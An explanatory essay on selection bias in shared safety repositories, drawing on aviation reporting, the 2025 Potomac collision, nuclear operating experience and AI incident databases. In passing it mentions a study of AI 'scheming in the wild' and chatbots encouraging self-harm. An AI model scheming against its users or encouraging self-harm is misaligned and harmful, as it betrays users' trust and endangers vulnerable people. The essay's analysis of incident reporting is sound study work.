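# Do shared repositories of safety practices spread what works, or only what is easy to report?

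## What a shared repository does and where bias enters

A shared safety repository is a collection that many organisations add to and draw on, so that one hospital, airline or software company can learn from what happened at another. Aviation authorities, nuclear operators, health services and funders of social programmes have run such collections for decades. Groups that follow artificial intelligence (AI) have started building their own more recently.

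There are two kinds of shared repository. An *incident repository* holds reports about things that went wrong. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or behaved in some other way that the repository counts as reportable, and the criteria vary. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) compare two repositories in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The AI Incident Database, whose contributors submit mostly news articles, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that counts an event as an incident only if harm followed, and files events that could plausibly have led to harm separately, as hazards. Many incident repositories are also meant to collect *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not. Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013)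 give the usual reason in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, which is that similar failures precede accidents and near misses, and the difference is whether some defence worked.

A *practice repository* holds measures that are said to make things safer or better, such as guidelines, training programmes or software tools. People use it to find remedies, rather than the warnings they would look for in an incident repository. In Digital Health's *Better reporting drives incident numbers*, the head of England's patient safety agency argued for sharing incident reports so that lessons "are not trapped within the walls of one facility". For practices, Wagstaff and Moonesinghe (2023) hope that good write-ups of hospital projects will allow "learning or replication elsewhere" (*Publishing quality improvement studies*).

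### From an event to a changed practice

Suppose the keypad on a hospital infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, sometimes registers one press as two, so a nurse types 5 and the pump runs at 55. For a shared repository to help prevent the same error elsewhere, eight things must happen in order: the event occurs, someone notices it, they judge it reportable, they report it, the repository's editors accept the report, someone analyses it, a different organisation changes a practice, and harm there goes down.

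Some harm is lost at the start because it never takes the form of an event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a 2026 analysis of 1,331 child-related AI incidents, points to growing dependency and subtle persuasion as harms that rarely produce a single moment anyone could report. The pump does produce such a moment, and the whole ward notices if the patient stops breathing, but perhaps nobody does if the patient is only drowsier than expected.

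After noticing the drowsiness, the nurse also has to connect it with the pump, rather than the illness or a typing error, before it looks like something to report. Mengesha and colleagues describe how the same failure can happen with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes. The lender eventually replaces the model, but no one ever names the pattern.

Someone must then write the report, which takes time and may bring blame. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathered cases of AI misbehaviour from posts on the social network X. It notes that a case could appear there only if the behaviour was dramatic enough to post about, the user understood what it meant, and no employer's confidentiality rule prevented the post.

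Whether a repository lists a report or practice depends on its *entry standard*, the evidence or quality it requires, and on where its editors look. Databases built on media coverage miss events that journalists don't cover, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that they over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. They can also count an event twice. The OECD monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so an event can be entered again if the press returns to it a month later.

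An accepted report may still contain too little detail to analyse. For example, "Patient over-sedated, pump replaced" gives no cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that public AI incident databases share this weakness, because their mostly high-level descriptions let people identify trends but seldom work out why incidents occurred. An analysis can also stop too early, for example by identifying a nurse's keying error but not the problem with the keypad that led to it. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from ESReDA, a European association of safety specialists, lists stopping at direct causes as a symptom of failed learning. It also lists "self-centeredness", meaning poor learning from other organisations' events.

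That second symptom relates to *uptake*, the adoption of a listed lesson or practice by organisations other than its source. Another hospital has to read about the keypad, recognise the problem in its own pumps and find the money to change them. *Designing System Reforms* reports researchers' concern that there is little evidence of anyone using incident data to find prevention strategies, and attributes this partly to the lack of a formal process for turning the data into preventive measures. Even after the change, harm may not fall if, for example, the hospital buys corrected pumps but still uses the old ones on busy nights.

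These losses multiply, because each step depends on the one before. Drupsteen and colleagues divide learning inside a firm into four stages (investigating, planning, intervening, evaluating) and multiply together the share of each stage that the firm performs correctly. If a firm performs 80% of each stage correctly, it learns 41% of what it could have. Their survey of Dutch safety professionals found that firms miss especially much of this potential at the evaluation stage, where they should check whether they took the agreed actions and whether those actions worked. The eight steps from the pump to safer wards elsewhere involve seven transitions. If 80% of events made it through each transition, only 21 in 100 would make it through all seven.

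If a repository missed every kind of event at the same rate, it would be smaller but still representative. *Selection bias*, a systematic difference between what a repository holds and what happened, arises because some events or results are more likely to enter than others.

### Visible and hidden failures

That distortion is easy to underestimate. Suppose there are 1,000 failures, of which 200 are visible and 800 are hidden. The *capture rate* of each kind is the share that reaches the repository.

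| Kind of failure | Happened | Capture rate | In the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Hidden | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 16% | 160 |

Visible failures make up 120 of the 160 reports, or 75%, but only 20% of actual failures. A safety manager who divides a budget in proportion to the reports will spend 75% of it on visible failures.

The error depends on the ratio between the capture rates, not their level. There is one visible failure for every four hidden ones, but visible failures are twelve times as likely to enter the repository (60% against 5%), so it holds three visible failures for every hidden one, a visible share of 75%. Capture rates of 6% and 0.5% would give the same share. More reporting can therefore make the repository less representative. If a campaign raises the capture rate for visible failures to 90% and leaves the rate for hidden ones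 unchanged, the repository grows from 160 reports to 220 and the visible share rises to 82%. Doubling the capture rate for hidden failures to 10% instead would add only 40 reports but lower the visible share to 60%.

Nobody can see any of this from the repository alone without an *outside sample*, a count made by another method, such as a survey or a review of records. For crime, the US government asks households every year about crimes they suffered, including those the police never heard of. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025), the police learned of 75% of motor vehicle thefts, 41% of burglaries and trespasses and 25% of other thefts. Anyone working from police reports alone would give car theft three times its true weight relative to other theft. For hospitals, *The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative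 setting* cites capture rates for adverse events from 4% to 50%. Where no survey exists, researchers can sometimes estimate the total from the overlap between two separate collections.

### How a useless practice gets a good average

Selective reporting can bias a practice repository even when every contributor is honest. Suppose many sites try a practice that has no effect, and random error spreads their measured results along a normal curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. If sites submit only gains above 10 points, about 16 in 100 will have one to submit by chance, and their average gain will be about 15 points. The repository will then list an ineffective practice as having a 15-point benefit, because every report it received shows a gain.

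The average of the submitted results is

$$\mu + \sigma\,\frac{\phi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{10-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the true effect, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ the height of the standard normal curve at $z$ and the area to its left. Putting in some practices that do work gives an uncomfortable result.

| True effect | Sites that submit | Average gain listed |
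|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 16% | 15.3 points |
| 5 points | 31% | 16.4 points |
| 10 points | 50% | 18.0 points |

A reader of the list could barely tell the useless practice from one that gains 10 points. The middle column separates them, but it requires knowing how many sites tried the practice and didn't report their results, which a collection of submissions doesn't show. A second measurement would also help, because if the 16 lucky sites all measured again and reported whatever they found, their average would fall to about zero.

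Something close to this has happened with nudges, small changes such as a reworded letter that aim to get more people to take up a service or pay a bill. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared all 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people, with the nudge trials in academic journals. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials. Across the units' complete records it raised take-up by 1.4 points, which is still an improvement but only about a sixth of the published figure. Their model attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by low statistical power, meaning that many of the journal trials were too small to detect a modest effect reliably. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) likewise describes the exaggeration as especially severe when power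 is low.

Researchers can filter out failures before editors see them. *The role of QI collaboratives in neonatology*, a review of joint improvement projects among newborn units, reports that every published project describes a positive outcome, although some of the participating hospitals did not improve. It also cites evidence that researchers hold back disappointing results more than journals reject them. *A scoping review of local quality improvement* expresses a strong suspicion that disappointing results from surgical projects in Britain are also held back. In business, Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* shows how managers who study only surviving firms can form false beliefs about what makes a firm succeed. According to Stanford GSB (2004), when Denrell asked some experts on best practices whether they had also looked at failures,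 one answer was that "we haven't looked at failures, but that's because we're interested in success".

A strict entry standard can still leave a repository biased if it selects for the wrong thing. In the example, the requirement of a large measured gain is itself the filter. Asking sites to register before they start and to publish all their results, as the neonatal review recommends, removes that filter.

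### Representative, adopted, effective

Arguments about repositories often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether the contents are representative, whether better practices are adopted more widely, and whether outcomes improve. A badly skewed incident repository can still save lives, because a single report of the doubled key press is enough if the manufacturer acts on it, even if nobody knows how common the fault was. The skew causes harm when people use the counts to set priorities or judge trends.

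Even if a repository listed only sound practices, its users could ignore the best of them. DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, asked 67 American city departments that had run 73 randomised trials of nudges which ones they still used. The departments had adopted 25% of the nudges with a zero or negative effect, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30% of those that clearly worked. Experts had predicted 11%, 23% and 47%. Adoption depended more on convenience. Departments kept 67% of the changes to a letter or email they already sent, but only 12% of those that needed a new communication. The three effectiveness groups contained only 16, 24 and 33 trials, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of quality on adoption. But the departments were better placed than someone browsing a repository, because they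 had evidence from their own trials, and the nudges they adopted still delivered only a third of the benefit of adopting all the effective ones.

Finding out whether outcomes improve is harder still. It requires a *follow-up check*, in which someone other than the adopter verifies that the lesson was put into practice, and then a comparison with places that did not adopt it, because harm rises and falls for many other reasons.

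### Why more reports can mean more harm or better reporting

It is tempting to skip all that and watch the number of reports. The trouble is that the number is a product of three things:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × capture rate

Exposure is the amount of use, such as flights, operations or conversations. A rise in any one factor raises the total. In the six months to September 2013, English health staff filed 8.9% more safety reports than in the same period a year earlier. The *Daily Mail* took this for a jump in the number of patients harmed, but the health service did not, according to Full Fact's *NHS safety* (2014). If harm and exposure had stayed the same, a rise in the capture rate from 10% to just under 11% would have produced the whole increase. The official position, in NHS England's *NaPSIR workbook commentary* (2022), is that rises generally reflect a better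 reporting culture and that a fall is not evidence of greater safety. The point about falls is right, but the claim about rises is an assumption unless an outside sample supports it, and a convenient one for a health service.

For AI, bias also comes from fast-growing exposure and changing press attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, says that public excitement brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. The paper's guess is that under-reporting is by far the larger effect.

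Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the factors behind incident counts, using conversations in which Americans turn to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Using percentages that OpenAI published about ChatGPT, and assuming that other chatbots perform alike, they estimate that such conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, while those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose only 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the harmful share of conversations fell by almost half. The database entries alone could not have shown this possible fall. The inputs are rough, though, and once the researchers allow for error, they give only 59% weight to the interpretation that use rose while harm per use fell.

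Four questions, then, apply to any shared repository, whether it holds cockpit errors, drug-education programmes or chatbot failures:

1. What gets in, and which events or results are likelier than others to do so?
2. Who checks it, both when an entry arrives and after someone claims to have acted on it?
3. What do users adopt, and do they choose the better entries or the easier ones?
4. Do outcomes improve, by some measure other than the repository's own count?

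## Aviation: confidential reports and the 2025 Washington collision

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood controllers in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain, as Connell recounts in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2016). United told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's safety newsletter *CALLBACK*.

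The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the rules of American aviation, started a reporting programme the following May. But the agency inviting pilots to describe their mistakes could also fine them or suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. So in April 1976 NASA, which does aeronautics research as well as space flight and cannot punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA still pays for it, except for the director, whom NASA pays.

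### What a pilot gets for reporting

A federal regulation bars the FAA from using an ASRS report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. But the FAA may learn of the same mistake some other way, for instance from a controller. It can then record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out:

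1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
4. The pilot sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have known about it.

The fourth condition requires pilots to prove that they reported to a system that keeps no names. NASA solves this problem with a strip at the top of the form that holds the pilot's name, address and a date stamp. Staff send the strip back to the pilot as proof and erase their own record of it.

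Two analysts read each report within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, and they can phone the reporter with questions. They combine reports of the same event, identify urgent hazards and choose which reports to analyze fully and include in the public database. Staff then remove anything that could identify someone and destroy the original. Every report gets at least a rough classification, but InvestigateWest reported some years ago that only about 20% were fully processed, at a time when funding had been flat since 1997. The public database therefore contains only some of the reports, which themselves cover only some of the events that occurred.

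The waiver also influences what people report. It most benefits pilots who broke a rule by accident and fear that somebody noticed. A pilot who saw something alarming but broke no rule gets no legal benefit from reporting it. This matters for the Washington collision because many of the close passes there broke no rule.

Protection does bring in reports. Air traffic controllers used to file about 1% of the system's reports. After they got their own protected reporting programme, which sends copies to NASA, their share rose to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. This was presumably because controllers became more willing to report, rather than because they saw more danger.

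### Two million reports and no rates

By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports. It took in about 400 a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA called the 2023 surge a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", as AVweb reported in *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. That may be right, but it is an assumption, which England's health service also makes about its own rising numbers. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, probably because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, not because safety culture collapsed and then recovered.

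News also affects how many reports people file. The system's director told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, that reports of pilots using the wrong runway spiked in 2006 after a fatal accident of that kind in Kentucky. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009) concludes that because reporting is voluntary, nobody can calculate reliable rates or trends from the reports. An ASRS count of near misses shows that at least that many people thought a near miss worth reporting.

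The system's managers put more weight on its alerts. When analysts spot a hazard, they send an anonymized message to whoever could fix it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA. In a 2023 alert, analysts warned that pilots at Los Angeles could mistake a closed stretch of pavement for a taxiway. The airport replied that it would enlarge the painted X on the pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. In another case, pilots and controllers had charts showing different directions for a holding pattern, and the FAA arranged to correct them.

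Alerts like these are useful, but NASA cannot make anyone act on them. Connell reports that from 2006 to 2015 the system issued 2,212 alerts and received 939 responses.

| What the recipient answered | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Took action because of the alert | 21% |
| Began action because of the alert, not yet complete | 11% |
| Had already begun action before the alert | 15% |
| Disputed the facts | 22% |
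| Had too little information to act | 12% |
| Agreed with the facts but saw no problem | 7% |
| Other answers | 12% |

That is about 200 responses reporting completed action, or one for every eleven alerts. The true figure could be higher, because some recipients may have fixed the problem without writing back, or lower, because the figures rely on recipients' own accounts and include no follow-up check. The disputed facts and missing information may be partly a result of confidentiality, since an airport manager who doubts a report cannot call the pilot. Recipients seem to have responded more often at the start. An early progress report, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, records responses to 108 of the first 130 alerts.

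A quarter of the alerts from 2014 to 2023 were about the condition and maintenance of airports, the most common subject. A faded marking is much easier to deal with than a badly placed flight route, because it has an obvious owner who can repaint it.

### The survey that should have supplied the missing rates

NASA tried to solve the problem of rates by asking pilots directly instead of waiting for reports. Its National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service grew out of a White House commission's 1997 goal of cutting the rate of fatal air accidents by 80 percent within ten years. Between 2001 and 2004, interviewers telephoned 25,105 airline pilots and 4,777 private and other non-airline pilots.

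They asked each pilot how many hours and flights the pilot had flown in a recent period, usually 60 days, and how often events such as bird strikes, engine failures or severe turbulence had occurred in that time. Dividing the events by the hours gives a rate. Because the interviewers drew pilots at random from a list, rather than hearing only from those who had something to report, this could have been a proper outside sample for ASRS. In a trial run, 81% of the pilots they telephoned took part.

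The researchers drew their sample from a public FAA register from which pilots could remove their names. Filtering it for airline pilots left about 36,000 people out of perhaps 100,000. One filter required a flight engineer's certificate, which favoured longer-serving pilots, so the sample had too many captains and too many pilots of large, long-haul aircraft. To test recall, five pilots tried to reconstruct their flights from memory and then checked their logbooks. The survey's methodologist then recommended asking about only one week, but serious events are so rare that this would have required a far larger sample, so the team settled on 60 days. Two pilots in one cockpit can also report the same bird, so adding up their answers does not give a count of birds.

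GAO found that, as of 2009, nobody had fully analysed the survey's data or tested them against another source. NASA had convened groups of aviation experts to judge whether the results were valid, but it never gave them the raw data, and the groups disbanded without agreeing.

The results would probably have "rested in benign neglect" if the Associated Press had not requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, according to AeroSafety World's *Questionnaire trouble* (2009). SpaceNews reports that NASA was criticized when the news agency published its story in October 2007, and that NASA began releasing edited versions of the results that December. NASA worried that someone could identify the pilots. GAO shared this concern but pointed out that other agencies safely give researchers sensitive data.

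Before releasing the survey data, NASA grouped the interviews by year and put flying hours into broad bands. The National Academies committee that assessed the survey had to work from this version. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) found that many reported event counts and flying hours were implausibly high, and that pilots often rounded their answers. Some questions asked about things a pilot could not know without an inspection after the flight, such as the source of smoke. Others combined airline flying with quite different kinds of flying, and the answers did not link events to types of aircraft. The committee recommended against using the public data to estimate rates or trends.

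GAO was less critical, calling the project a successful proof of concept whose flaws a new survey could overcome. Both GAO and the committee accepted that a survey of pilots can measure what voluntary reports cannot, and both found that this one needed better sampling and a plan for analysing the answers. The committee also accepted that steady biases would partly cancel out in a trend. The survey needed to be improved and then repeated, like the crime survey that the US government runs every year. NASA instead handed a web version to the airline pilots' union, which had no plans to continue the survey in its original form, and the capture rate of ASRS remained unknown.

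### Before the collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional airliner coming in to land at Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The airliner was approaching runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found in its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), that the helicopter was flying above that maximum. According to the report, a helicopter over the bank at 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach, and closer if it drifted towards the runway.

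The NTSB's preliminary report, released in March 2025, counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. FLYING's *NTSB Urges 'Immediate Action' at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* called these "near misses", which is too strong for most of them. Controllers at the airport relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot confirms seeing the other aircraft and agrees to stay clear of it, and the radar data do not show when pilots were using it. A narrower count, of passes within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, still came to 85, or about one every two weeks.

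For one airport, these radar counts provide the outside sample that the pilot survey did not. Readers can use the final report to compare the counts with what people reported.

| Source | Period | Close encounters per year | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS public database | 1988–2024 | 0.9 | Anyone |
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | 2020–2024 | 17.9 | The airline, a shared data programme |
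| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 2.1 | FAA, the shared programme |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | 8.2 | FAA, the shared programme |
| Army near-miss reports | 2019–2025 | 0 | Army |
| Radar, within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 vertically | 2021–2024 | 26 | FAA, the shared programme |
| Radar, within 500 feet, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | 2018–2025 | 67 | FAA |

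The public NASA database captured about 3% of the 26 very close passes a year. This figure is rough because the periods differ and reporters judged for themselves what counted as close. Pilots' reports to their airlines seem to have captured a much larger share. Airlines pass many of these reports to NASA, so some of the loss probably happened after pilots had written them, when analysts chose which to process fully.

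Automatic data could also miss close encounters. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that first warns of nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, orders the pilots to climb or descend. It gives no orders below 900 feet, because too many would be needless near the ground. By this measure Reagan National looked safer than average, with 13.9 orders per 10,000 flights against 21.7 nationwide. It ranked 114th out of 257 airports, so an analyst using the ranking would have looked elsewhere first. But the helicopters around Washington flew unusually low. On most of the FAA's other helicopter charts, any recommended altitudes were above 1,000 feet. On the night of the collision, the airliner's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact and never received an order to climb or descend.

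### Who knew, and why the route stayed

Most of the data went to the FAA. Its air traffic division had the radar records and the controllers' reports, and some access to what pilots had told their airlines. The division also took part in ASIAS, the shared data programme in which a contractor pools information from more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines. ASIAS analysts had noticed some collision risk near two bridges, but the 900-foot cut-off excluded events closer to the airport. The airline involved, PSA, saw the pooled data three to six months late and had no access to the FAA's radar measures of how close aircraft came to each other.

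The Army did not take part in ASIAS, routinely look at the FAA's public data, or monitor how its helicopters flew. In the 13 months before the collision, 260 of the 523 flights on the northern stretch of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at some point. Army pilots in the brigade concerned had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. They said they felt free to raise concerns, so fear of punishment does not seem to be the reason. The NTSB recommended that the Army survey its pilots to find out why they were not reporting hazards.

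Helicopter operators often did not know that they had been in a close call. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system reacts to a helicopter that lacks one, only the airliner's crew gets the warning, and the FAA had no set process for telling the helicopter's operator. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had been setting off these warnings. This is only one case, but it suggests that part of the remedy was simply to tell operators about the warnings.

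But controllers in the tower had identified the hazard years before the collision, so scattered data does not explain the failure. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the approach to runway 33. Members remembered raising the proposal again later. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or "continuity of government operations". The NTSB could find no record of the proposals or of any answer.

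The group then made a more modest proposal in 2022, which was to warn pilots by marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The aircraft later collided at one of them. The FAA's chart office rejected the proposal because hotspots are a symbol for hazards on the ground and the specification for this kind of chart did not include them. It did adopt the changes to helicopter zones in the same package, which were meant to reduce noise.

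Other checks that might have caught the problem also failed. FAA rules require a yearly review of every helicopter chart, but the agency could not produce a record of one for Washington. An automated system flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The FAA staff who reviewed them looked mainly for rule violations and classified none as a near midair collision.

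In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first blamed the FAA for placing the route so close to a runway approach, failing to review it, and failing to act on recommendations. It also found that the helicopter crew failed to keep visual separation, that the controller was overloaded, and that Army pilots didn't know about errors in their altimeters. Moving the route would very probably have saved lives that night, but marking a hotspot might not have.

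So the main failure was in responding to warnings, not in collecting them. The reports were few and skewed, but together with the controllers' own experience they were enough to locate the hazard, and a hundred times as many would have gone to the same offices. Nobody had a duty to answer the proposal in writing, with reasons, and nobody outside the FAA's air traffic division had the job of checking that it was answered. This case is famous because it ended in disaster, while warnings that the FAA heeded led to no crash that would be investigated, so the collision cannot show how often good warnings are ignored. It does show that a good warning can be ignored for twelve years even in a country with half a century of confidential reporting and radar records of nearly every flight.

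The FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the collision. The NTSB has since recommended a public database of objectively defined close encounters and a process for promptly notifying everyone involved in one. These too are only recommendations. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA had told the board that it would not pursue further requirements for a traffic-display technology that the board had been urging for years.

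## Nuclear power: shared operating experience with inspections behind it

American nuclear operators missed a warning of their own in the 1970s. They responded by setting up an organisation that visits its members to check whether they have acted on one another's experience. NASA's reporting system has no such visits.

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost the water flow that carries its heat away. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out, then stuck open after the pressure had fallen. The valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. As steam escaped, water surged up into the tank, so the operators saw the level rise while the reactor was losing water. They seem to have trusted the level and interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they shut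 a backup valve on the same pipe. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and nothing serious followed (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979).

On 28 March 1979 the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. This time the reactor was near full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. The operators had again cut back the emergency water. Derivan, the shift supervisor during the Davis-Besse event, later defended them in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, arguing that they had followed their training.

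The commission found several failures to pass on the lesson. Babcock & Wilcox and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both investigated the 1977 event, but neither told other plants what the operators should have done. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but nobody followed this up. The company also did not tell its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants. When an engineer at another utility raised a similar concern, the company took nine months to reply.

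Better sharing might not have been enough, because Three Mile Island handled reports from other plants poorly. The people who screened the reports had no nuclear background, and their summaries could take months to reach the staff who needed them. The training department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants.

### Notices that plants must act on

The commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit in Atlanta. Every company licensed to run an American nuclear plant is a member. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026. The institute has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from dues, and a staff of about 375, some of them on loan from the plants.

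Aviation reporting programs encourage individual pilots to report by protecting them from punishment, whereas INPO requires companies to report. A plant must send its most urgent reports within six working days of discovering a problem, and full reports on routine matters within 90 days. INPO's analysts screen each report for significance and turn those with wide relevance into notices at four levels.

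| Level | Contents | What the plant must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendations after significant events, or on a critical issue or worsening trend | Comply, and show inspectors that the response worked |
| 2 | Recommendations on a concern that matters for safety or reliability across the industry | Comply, and show inspectors that the response worked |
| 3 | Important events and their lessons, without recommendations | Review, and act where appropriate |
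| 4 | Analysis of notable trends, without recommendations | Review, and act where appropriate |

The grading keeps the compulsory list short enough for plants to complete. It also gives INPO's analysts a lot of influence, since a lesson they place at level 3 comes with no specific action for an inspector to verify.

### The inspectors and the private room

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described its inspections as of around 2010. A team of about 20 people visited each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and up to two more writing and reviewing their findings. They also watched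 operators handle emergencies in a simulator, the kind of test that might have exposed the misunderstanding about the pressuriser.

The visits follow up on the notices and also help practices spread. A maintenance manager who spends two weeks examining another plant sees how it solves familiar problems and can bring the solutions back to their own plant. INPO expected to borrow about 650 such visitors in 2025.

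INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and tells them every site's grade. At the time of the oil spill commission's report, about 40% of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain the grade to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

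Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said that "when the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately". Morris told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his company's one nuclear plant, but knew less about its coal-fired units. He said rivals put up with INPO's oversight because "we sink or swim together". After Three Mile Island, every owner knew that an accident at the worst-run plant could close the others, which gave them a reason to care about a competitor's maintenance that most industries lack.

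A poor evaluation can cost a company money as well as embarrass it, because members let INPO send its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the insurer they own together, and the results affect their premiums. A plant with a poor grade can't easily switch insurers, because this one writes essentially all the property cover for American nuclear utilities, as Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports. If a company still will not act, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and, as a last step, suspend its membership. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule and the owner does not report it, INPO also undertakes to make sure that the federal regulator, the NRC, finds out.

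### Fewer shutdowns, and too many explanations

American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island, and more than 90% of the time from 2007 to 2010. INPO says the typical plant now does slightly better than that. It also reports far fewer unplanned shutdowns, more reliable safety systems and fewer plants with low grades. A plant cannot hide a shutdown from the NRC or the electricity grid, so shutdowns are a much better measure than the number of reports in a voluntary system. The improvement is therefore real, and utility executives credit INPO with much of it.

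It is impossible to say how much credit INPO deserves. Every American plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC tightened its own rules after the same accident. Competition in electricity markets later made each idle day more expensive, which gave owners a reason to prevent breakdowns regardless of INPO's assessments. Some owners closed troubled plants, which raised the industry average. Staff also gained decades of practice on the same machines, though ageing parts worked against improvement.

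Running time is also only loosely related to safety. It rises when a plant has fewer breakdowns, but also when its owner puts off a necessary shutdown.

INPO's campaigns against particular faults offer slightly better evidence because they start and stop. Between 1999 and 2003, main generator failures doubled, and the emergency shutdowns they caused rose from about two a year to five. INPO began sending specialist teams to plants in 2004 and suspended the visits once performance had improved. Generator problems later increased again, and INPO resumed its monitoring in 2016.

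One would expect this if the visits worked, but it could also happen if they did nothing, because INPO chooses its targets when they look bad. Suppose 20 kinds of equipment each cause an average of two shutdowns a year, and nothing about them changes. In about two years out of three, at least one kind will cause five or more by chance. Its count will usually fall the next year whether or not anyone visits. The generator trouble seems to have lasted too long for chance to be the most likely explanation, but the same problem applies to every campaign that begins with a bad period and ends with a good one.

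Some of INPO's figures are unfavorable. Emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. The industry wants to halve consequential events from their 2021 level by 2030, and INPO admits that this is "proving to be challenging".

### Davis-Besse again

In March 2002 workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse found a hole in its lid. Cooling water, which contains boric acid in this type of reactor, had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick was left to hold in water at very high pressure. The lining held, but a break would have drained cooling water from the reactor much faster than the stuck valve had in 1977.

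The plant had ample warning. In 1988 the NRC had written to operators about boric acid corrosion and asked them for programmes to control it. In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked operators about theirs. It wanted Davis-Besse inspected by the end of that year, but the owner persuaded it to wait until February 2002. Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid during earlier refuelling shutdowns but had not cleaned them all off. An NRC task force later concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had all failed to follow up relevant operating experience.

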